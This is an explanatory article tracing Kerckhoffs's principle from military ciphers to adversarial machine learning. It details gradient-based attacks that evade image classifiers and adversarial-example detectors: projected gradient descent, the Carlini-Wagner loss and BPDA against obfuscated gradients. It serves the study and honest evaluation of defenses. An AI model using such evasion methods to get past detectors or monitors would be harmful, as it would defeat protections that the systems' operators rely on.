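# The security assumption that attackers know the defense, and how it fared in machine learning

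## What security engineers assume about attackers

Ciphers are meant to keep messages secret from everyone but the intended reader. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the correspondents can change at will. Computer security engineers adopted a broader version, judging any defense, such as a login system, by whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. From about 2004, researchers applied the same standard to machine learning, in which software learns its behavior from example data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. By then spammers had learned to fool such software, and the people defending it needed a way to tell defenses that worked from those that only appeared to.

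### Why cryptographers gave up secret methods

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, wrote *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) for armies that had recently adopted the telegraph. *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* (Guillot, 2013) explains that armies now had to protect a whole communication system with many users, where earlier they had protected single letters. Unlike a few friends, commanders in the field cannot agree on a new cipher whenever they like.

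Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. Some are for convenience, such as working over the telegraph and needing only one operator. The lasting ones concern security. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, even if not mathematically. Its design must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they choose.

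When Kerckhoffs wrote about secrecy, he meant keeping the material part of the system secret, meaning its tables, codebooks and machines. He argued that if too many people hold the secret, any battle in which one of them fights may expose it, even if no clerk takes a bribe. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lerida. A lost key is easier to replace than a lost codebook, because the army has to agree on a new word rather than replace every copy of the book.

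Kerckhoffs also complained that nobody tested the ciphers in use. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the message within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would then stop making the mistakes that give keys away.

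Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the rule a formal assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each possible key. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender picked. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶.

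Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. The first was that uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. A codebreaker who knows that a message uses one of three well-known ciphers has to try three ciphers instead of one. This works only when the codebreaker can list the candidates. For a wholly new cipher, Shannon relied on the second answer, that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually find it out. Game theorists reason similarly when they choose a strategy on the assumption that the opponent will discover it.

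Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design is that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which people can guard, and never on attackers' ignorance. Keeping the mechanism separate from the keys lets many reviewers examine it without weakening it, and lets a skeptical user check that the system is good enough before trusting it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that no one can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints their list of design principles for a university security course.

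"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) notes a dissent in a footnote, mostly from people used to military security. The dissenters agreed that a mechanism must not depend on secrecy, but they wanted to keep its design secret anyway because an attacker who has to probe an unknown design must do more work and is more likely to be detected. The two positions are compatible, since an organization can design a defense as if attackers know how it works and still keep the design secret.

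### Which secrets a defense may keep

A defense that uses a key depends on a secret, so the rule against secret methods must distinguish acceptable secrets from bad ones. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who quote this rule often forget the requirement about changing keys. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes the two together to mean that any secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

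*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, sets two requirements for anything a defender keeps secret. The secret must be easily replaceable, meaning that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be non-extractable, meaning that an attacker who can send inputs to the system and see the outputs should learn nothing about the secret.

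A defense can depend on keeping an encryption key secret. A computer can generate a new random key almost instantly, and if the cipher is sound, an attacker can watch many messages being encrypted without getting closer to learning the key.

An image classifier gives each picture a score for every possible label and answers with the label that scores highest. Suppose a defender tries to confuse attackers by adding the same random vector, a list of numbers, to the scores of every picture. An attacker who has the model can compute the plain scores, say (2.0, 0.5), and subtract them from the scores the defended system returns, say (2.3, 0.1), to get the vector (0.3, −0.4). The defender can easily replace the vector, but the next query reveals the new one too, so the vector fails the extraction test. If the defender instead draws a new vector for every query, the attacker may know the distribution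 the numbers come from, just as Shannon's enemy knows the probabilities of the keys, but still cannot predict the next draw.

### Threat models and adversarial examples

No defense stops every conceivable attacker, so a defender has to say which attacker the defense is meant to stop. This statement, called the threat model, covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker under no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

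These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. The attacker may want any error or a specific one. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless.

Researchers usually limit an attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. The attacker must keep $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Which changes are allowed depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ as much as on $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, every pixel may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, the altered picture looks the same to most people. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square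 root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the others change little. An attack that exceeds the stated budget may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not break the defense, which was only claimed to work within that budget.

Limits on how much an attacker can change an input suit images better than most other data. For malware, the size of the change doesn't matter as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. A model that passes may still fail against such an attacker.

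Security engineers distinguish two main levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, the numbers set by training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries or with access to only the final label and not the scores. Even then, by Kerckhoffs's reasoning, the defender should expect the attacker to know what kind of defense is running. A defense that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a defense that resists black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

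### Searching for the worst case

Ordinary testing cannot stand in for an attacker because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and would need roughly 700 million tries for an even chance. After a million clean results, the tester cannot tell this system from one that never fails.

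An attacker searches for failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. The attacker starts from an input that the system handles correctly, makes small changes, and keeps those that move the output closer to a failure. An input that causes a failure may work repeatedly. The same search is useful to people who aren't worried about attackers, because if a capable attacker tries hard and finds nothing, the system is also much less likely to fail by chance.

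Carlini and colleagues express the quantity of interest as the worst-case loss within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label for $x$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the allowed alteration that increases the loss the most. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over naturally occurring inputs. Without the maximum, the formula is the ordinary average loss, which anyone can estimate from a few thousand samples.

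The maximum is hard to compute. A 32-by-32-pixel color picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker may move each one up or down by as much as 8, each has up to 17 possible values, and the number of allowed pictures can have nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, so an evaluator approximates the maximum with the best search available.

The basic search is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2017. It repeats one update:

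$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around the original picture. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker uses only the direction and moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ toward higher loss. If a pixel ends up too far from its original value, the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ moves it back to the edge of the budget. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new picture and repeats the process, often for dozens of rounds. The attack is called projected gradient descent, although it raises the loss. Training uses the same calculus to lower the loss by adjusting the model's weights, and leaves the pictures unchanged.

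Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access. The update above is for the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and an attacker under a different budget would change the step and the projection.

These searches produce the usual measure of a defense, its robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that none does, so reported robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Evaluators who run several attacks should count an input as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. If one attack fools the model on 40 pictures out of 100 and another fools it on a different 40, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but 20% against an attacker who can use either.

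### From spam filters to neural networks

The assumption that attackers know the defense reached machine learning through spam filtering, well before projected gradient descent. Early statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers modified the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers moved on to new ones.

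In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a game. Their filter adds up the evidence for and against spam from a message's features and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows the filter completely and looks for the edits that bring the total below the threshold with the least harm to the message, since a message altered too far no longer sells anything. The spammer makes the edits only if getting through is worth more than what they take away from the message. Dalvi and colleagues granted that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice but adopted it as the standard assumption of game theory.

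They then built a filter that anticipates those edits, and in their spam experiments it did far better than an ordinary one. But the simulated spammer assumed that the filter took no account of spammers, and planned its edits against the ordinary version. The test was lenient by Kerckhoffs's standard, because the spammer knew the old defense but not the new one. Dalvi and colleagues only briefly discussed the continuing game, in which the spammer responds to the new filter.

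Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn from queries alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then changes the blocked message to match the passed one, feature by feature, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must affect the verdict. The attacker finds the exact point where the verdict changes, then varies every other feature in turn to see how much of it flips the verdict again. For a linear filter, which scores a message by a weighted sum of its features, this recovers all the weights to any desired precision with a manageable number of queries.

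That method needs features that vary continuously. When features are either present or absent, as words are, even deciding whether a given feature matters can be computationally intractable. Lowd and Meek proved that, if every change counts equally, an attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using only queries.

This result supported the assumption they had criticized more than it undermined it. An attacker can extract a linear filter's weights by querying it, so a defender who relies on keeping them secret is assuming the attacker won't try. Spammers were also using tricks that needed no mathematics. In one, which Lowd and Meek call a good word attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail.

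In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that tamper with a model's training data from attacks that probe the finished model. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. They tested an attacker who knew the detector fully and one who had to train a substitute and attack that. The same year Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks mislabel photographs. Most research on adversarial examples in the following years concerned images.

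### Two habits from security

Security engineers brought to machine learning the habit of testing a defense against attackers who know how it works. An attack that such an attacker designs for a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. In a static evaluation, the defender instead runs a fixed set of existing attacks that were not designed for that defense. Codebreakers routinely design adaptive attacks against ciphers. To attack a machine-learning defense adaptively, an attacker works out why the known attacks fail and then builds one that succeeds.

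The other habit, the patching expectation, comes from software maintenance. Engineers treat a vulnerability as a separate flaw that someone can find and fix for good. For example, a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, an attacker uses the gap to take over the program, and the vendor ships a corrected version. That hole then stays shut, and the rest of the program runs as before. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws, which left finding and fixing them as the practical course. Lowd and Meek reasoned similarly when they defended publishing methods that a spammer could use, because they believed that learning the weaknesses of current classifiers was the only way to fix them in the future.

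## Ten detectors of adversarial images, 2017

In late 2015, defensive distillation looked like one of the few defenses against adversarial images that worked. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted it from a method for training one neural network on the outputs of another. A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The softmax can first divide the logits by a constant, the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly.

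In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to every training image, so a sloppy seven may count as 60% seven and 40% one. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to react less sharply to small changes in a picture. Their attack fooled an ordinary network on 95.89% of attempts with handwritten digits and the distilled one on 0.45%. On small color pictures, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped a second existing attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in a single step.

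Both tests were static evaluations. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attacks had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1. Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture a logit of 3 for "seven" and 1 for "one", which the softmax turns into 88% and 12%. A distilled network gives roughly 300 and 100. The probability of a one is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

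Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to Papernot's attack. The modified attack made a distilled network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it is no evidence that distillation removed any adversarial examples.

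A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced stronger attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. In the original distillation experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 had cut an earlier attack's success rate from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. With the new attacks, the temperature did not affect how much an attacker had to change an image. The inventors of distillation conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a variant.

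### Three attackers

By 2017, several groups had stopped trying to classify adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect them, so that the system could reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They worked mainly with two standard collections, MNIST (70,000 gray pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes).

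Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker, who differed in what they knew about the defense. An unaware attacker makes adversarial examples for the plain classifier and does not know there is a detector. A fully informed attacker knows the detection method and all the detector's parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. A partly informed attacker knows the method and how the defender trained the detector, but not its parameters or the exact training data.

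Carlini and Wagner credited this scheme to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), the study of malicious PDF files first presented in 2013. However, that study defines only the two informed attackers. When its partly informed attacker trains a substitute classifier, the attacker labels the training data by querying the real one if possible. Attacking the substitute works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model often fools another model trained separately for the same task.

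### The attacker's loss function

All three attackers used the same search, which Carlini and Wagner had developed against distillation. Projected gradient descent fixes a budget and looks for the worst picture within it. This search looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer the attacker wants:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

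The first term is the squared distance between the original picture $x$ and the altered one $x'$. In the second, $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker has picked. For example, an attacker may want the network to classify a picture of a seven as a two. If the logit for "seven" is 9 and the logit for "two" is 4, then $\ell$ is 5. As the attacker alters the picture the gap shrinks, and once $\ell$ falls below zero the network classifies the picture as a two. The number $\kappa$ sets how far past that point the search goes. At $\kappa = 0$ it stops as soon as the logit for "two" is the largest, while at $\kappa = 20$ it continues until that logit leads by 20, which gives what Carlini and Wagner call a high-confidence example.

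The constant $c$ sets how much the search favors the wrong label over a small change to the image. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes and the network still classifies it correctly. If it is too large, the search ignores the size of the change. The attacker therefore tries a range of values and keeps the smallest that produces the wrong label.

Working with logits instead of probabilities matters for the same reason distillation had seemed to work. For one loss function based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. Any $c$ large enough to move the search away from the original is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. They compared seven loss functions, and the best found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than the worst, cross-entropy,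 which earlier researchers had mostly recommended.

The search sets no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so its success rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change, which Carlini and Wagner call distortion. They measure it as an $\ell_2$ distance, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. A defense helps if it forces the attacker to make changes that people would notice.

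### One detector, three results

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from a model's training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. One of their two methods adds a label for adversarial images, so a digit classifier with ten labels gets an eleventh. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples for it, and then trained a new network on the original images with their usual labels and the adversarial images with the eleventh.

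They expected their method to escape the arms race that had overtaken distillation. They did not assume an ignorant attacker, since they ran their attacks directly on the defended network, but they used existing attacks. The network flagged more than 99% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method and about 84% of those altered by Papernot's attack on distillation. When they trained it only on fast gradient sign images, it flagged fewer than 10% of the images from Papernot's attack and the rest fooled it, which looks like a warning in hindsight.

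Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defense and trained it on examples from their own, stronger attack. Against an attacker unaware of it, the defense flagged 98.5% of the altered digits and correctly classified half of the rest, so fewer than 1% of attempts worked.

The fully informed attacker succeeded every time. The attack needed no new technique, because its loss function already compares the target label with every other label, including the eleventh, "adversarial", so an image that scores highest as "two" is not flagged. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 against the undefended network to 2.26 against the defended one, equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit by about 7% and 8% of the full range, respectively.

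The same detector scores so differently against the two attackers because their searches end at different pictures. The unaware attacker stops at the nearest picture that the plain classifier gets wrong, and the detector was trained to recognize pictures found this way. The informed attacker continues until the detector no longer reacts, which happens only slightly farther from the original.

To test a partly informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training pictures in half. The defender trained a network with the eleventh label on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute on the other. When the attacker made adversarial examples for the substitute and tried them on the defender's network, 98% worked, with a mean distortion of 5.3. The same procedure also worked 98% of the time when neither side used the defense, with a distortion of 5.1, so the detector raised the distortion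 by only 4%. Transfer requires more distortion because the attacker must overshoot to allow for differences between the two networks. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes to a digit at about 3.8, so the changes in this attack were probably visible.

The partly informed attacker resembles Kerckhoffs's enemy, who knows the method but not the key. The detector's parameters serve as the key, but they protect it much less than a key protects a good cipher. A codebreaker who guesses the wrong key learns nothing, while an attacker who trains a similar network gets one that makes nearly the same mistakes. The defender would therefore gain little by retraining with new parameters every day.

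### Merging a classifier and a detector

Another group, Gong and colleagues, had proposed nearly the same defense, except that they trained the detector as a separate network with a single output. That leaves the attacker with two networks to fool and a search that attacks one. Carlini and Wagner joined the two into a single function $G$ with one more output than the classifier has labels:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1\end{cases}$$

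Here $N$ is the number of labels, $Z_F$ gives the classifier's logits, and $Z_D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags an image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra entry is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which exceeds every real label's logit, and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra entry is 4, and $G$ outputs the classifier's label. An attacker who gets $G$ to output "two" has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector in one search.

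Carlini and Wagner chose this function from the many with that property because its values stay on the same scale as the logits, so a single $c$ works throughout the search. The unaware attacker got past Gong's detector about 2% of the time, while the attack on $G$ succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, which neither group had claimed to defend, the two detectors failed even against the unaware attacker. They could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

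### The other eight

The remaining methods looked for traces of tampering in different places. In the table, the baseline for distortions on digits is 2.05, the figure for an undefended network. False alarms are ordinary pictures that the detector rejects.

| Method | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A second network reads the classifier's inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10: flags 81%, with 28% false alarms | Evades it; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227, still invisible |
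| Principal components of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on digits; finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by leaving the later components alone |
| Classifying from only the main components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | No separate test | Digits: easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers (Li and Li) | Digits: first stage flags 62%, with 37% false alarms | No separate test |
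| Statistical test on batches of images (Grosse and colleagues) | Misses batches of 100 digits and of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | No separate test |
| Density of the last hidden layer (Feinman and colleagues) | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Digits: evades it at distortion 3.81 |
| Random dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Flags 75% of digits and 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures | 98% success; distortion 3.68 on digits, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
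| Blurring the image first (Li and Li) | Digits: undoes 80% of attacks | Distortion does not rise |

The dropout detector gave Carlini and Wagner the most trouble. It runs the picture through the network 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. They first merged this measure of variation with the classifier, as they had for Gong's detector, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The measure uses probabilities, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. They then dropped the merged function, drew several fixed versions of the randomized network, and minimized the sum of the attack's losses over all of them. A picture that fools every version is likely to get steady answers, and this attack worked 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported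 a fairly good detector, which shows that the reliability of a test against an informed attacker depends on the person who plays the attacker.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that six of the ten methods were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the defense. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. These totals are hard to reconcile with the result for the dropout detector, which made the attacker change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much as without it. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defense they had not completely broken, although the altered pictures still looked normal to people.

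Carlini and Wagner attacked their own reconstructions of seven of the ten detectors, which may have been weaker than the originals, because they could not get the code even after asking for it. They found the detector on inner layers very hard to train, and a better-trained version might have caught more images from an attacker unaware of it. Better training seems less likely to have stopped an attacker who searches through the detector itself. The methods that added a second network or more layers did worst. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, because an attacker who can fool one network can use the same search to fool two. Detectors for language models failed the same way in 2025.

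### Traces of one attack

The ten methods were based on the idea that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some lasting way. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, the easiest to check, used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much natural images vary along them. The last patterns contributed heavily to adversarial digits and very little to natural ones.

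Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images. MNIST digits are centered, so the border pixels are almost always exactly black, and the last components mostly describe those pixels. An attack that does not account for this leaves faint gray values along the border. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images fill the frame. An informed attacker can avoid the later components on MNIST. In slides for a talk on the study, Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to separate the artifacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

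Grosse and colleagues' argument that a difference must exist is too weak to build a detector on, even if it is right. A statistical test with unlimited data and computing time would find any difference between two collections of images, but the practical approximation found none in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Feinman's density method, which scores how typical a picture is of its supposed label, rated 80% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures as more typical than the originals. The attacker also chooses which adversarial examples to send, so a detector that relies on a property most of them share fails if the attacker can find some without it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody yet knew of an intrinsic property that separates the two kinds of image, though ten failures do not prove that none exists.

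Grosse and colleagues added a footnote to their paper conceding that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, but noting that such attacks take more computation. That is true, but Carlini and Wagner had found in 2016 that none of their own attacks needed more than a few minutes per image.

### Regret over the unaware attacker

Carlini and Wagner included the unaware attacker as a minimum test. They wrote that any defense should pass it easily, and that a detector that fails it will also fail the other two tests. Six of the ten methods did badly on it, although the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. The detector that added an eleventh label caught 98.5% of adversarial images from an unaware attacker, but none from an attacker who knew about the defense.

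Other researchers could take all three attackers in this well-known study as reasonable standards, including the one that is easiest to beat. In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had used that attacker only to show that some defenses were useless even against it. They regretted not having made this explicit, and discouraged researchers from citing their study to justify testing against an unaware attacker.

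## Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

By early 2018, researchers who proposed a defense against adversarial images routinely tested it with searches like projected gradient descent, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. In January, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, announced its accepted papers. Three days later, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, claimed on a webpage to have broken seven of the accepted defenses, according to Zeus News.

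Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but gave no mathematical proof. It excluded two defenses that came with proofs and one whose inventors claimed only black-box robustness. The white-box attacker has full access to the model and knows the defense, except for any random numbers the defense has yet to draw. Each attack had to stay within the perturbation limit that the defense's inventors had specified.

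Athalye and colleagues broke six of the nine defenses completely and one partially, and could not push the other two below their claimed robustness. In all seven broken defenses, adversarial examples still existed within the perturbation budget, but following the gradient no longer found them. Defensive distillation had the same effect, because its gradients rounded to zero. Researchers already called this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose design inevitably causes it.

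In a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues pointed out that most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation. But the inventors mostly tested their defenses with attacks that follow the gradient, and the defenses had made the gradient useless.

Some of the defenses were non-differentiable on purpose. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed cleaning each picture before the network classifies it, and argued that a strong cleaning step should be "non-differentiable and randomized". They faulted earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, since an attacker who knew about those defenses could adjust to them. Yet their own experiments tested only attackers who did not know about the cleaning step, and they left attacks designed against it to future work. They also saw adversarial training, in which a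 network learns from attacks generated during its training, as having a disadvantage because the finished network is differentiable and therefore open to attack. Adversarial training turned out to be one of the two approaches whose claims survived.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or points the wrong way, usually because the defense includes a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly. For example, Guo and colleagues' simplest cleaning step reduced the 256 brightness levels per color in an ordinary picture to 8. One way to do this is to divide the range into eight bands of 32 levels and replace every value with the middle of its band, so values from 96 to 127 become 112 and values from 128 to 159 become 144. The rounding removes most small adversarial changes.

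The defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the classifier. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels in total and moves it by 2 levels per round. One pixel has the value 124.

1. The attacker runs the picture through the defended system. The pixel becomes 112, and the classifier gives the right answer.
2. The attacker computes how the loss depends on the classifier's input. Suppose the slope at 112 is 0.3, so a brighter pixel would raise the loss.
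3. To find how the loss depends on the original pixel, calculus requires multiplying this slope by the slope of $g$. But 123 and 125 also become 112, so the slope of $g$ is 0, and 0.3 × 0 = 0. The same happens at nearly every pixel, and the search cannot move.
4. The attacker uses 1 in place of the slope of $g$. The product is now 0.3, and because it is positive, the pixel moves up to 126.
5. In the next round the cleaned pixel is still 112, so the attacker gets the same slope and moves the pixel to 128. The cleaned value jumps to 144.

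The attacker has changed the pixel by 4 levels, and the classifier receives a change of 32. In symbols, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

which is the gradient of the undefended classifier, measured at the cleaned picture.

Using 1 as the slope is reasonable because a cleaning step has to leave the picture roughly as it was, or the classifier would no longer recognize it. In the example, $g$ rises by 32 for every 32 levels of $x$, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope is 0 at almost every point. The approximation wastes many steps. If pixel values are spread evenly, a budget of 8 lets the attacker push only about a quarter of the pixels across the edge of a band in the desired direction. Athalye and colleagues found that such attacks often need more rounds, but the errors average out well enough over many of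 them.

Athalye and colleagues called the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The forward pass computes the system's answer, and the backward pass works back from it to the gradient. The attacker keeps the real defense on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack worked much less well or not at all, because the attacker was then searching for pictures that fool a different system from the one the defender runs.

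When a defense does more than clean the picture, the stand-in has to resemble the step it replaces. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel passes a threshold. They also trained their network on attacks they designed, and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

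Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy under attack then fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the encoding with adversarial training, which was worse than the 47% for adversarial training alone. They attributed this shortfall to the attack Buckman and colleagues had used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for a better one.

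Athalye and colleagues also defeated Guo and colleagues' more elaborate cleaning steps. One discards random pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture consistent with the rest. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches cut from clean photographs. In Guo and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the strongest defenses kept more than 60% accuracy against changes of about 1% of a picture's overall magnitude. With changes of that size, Athalye and colleagues made the network give the wrong answer of their choice every time.

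Guo and colleagues tested their defenses against attackers who knew nothing about the cleaning step, so it is debatable whether this attack stayed within the original threat model. But they wanted to build defenses that would still work when the attacker had information about them, and these defenses failed against such an attacker. According to a footnote in the study, quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the process.

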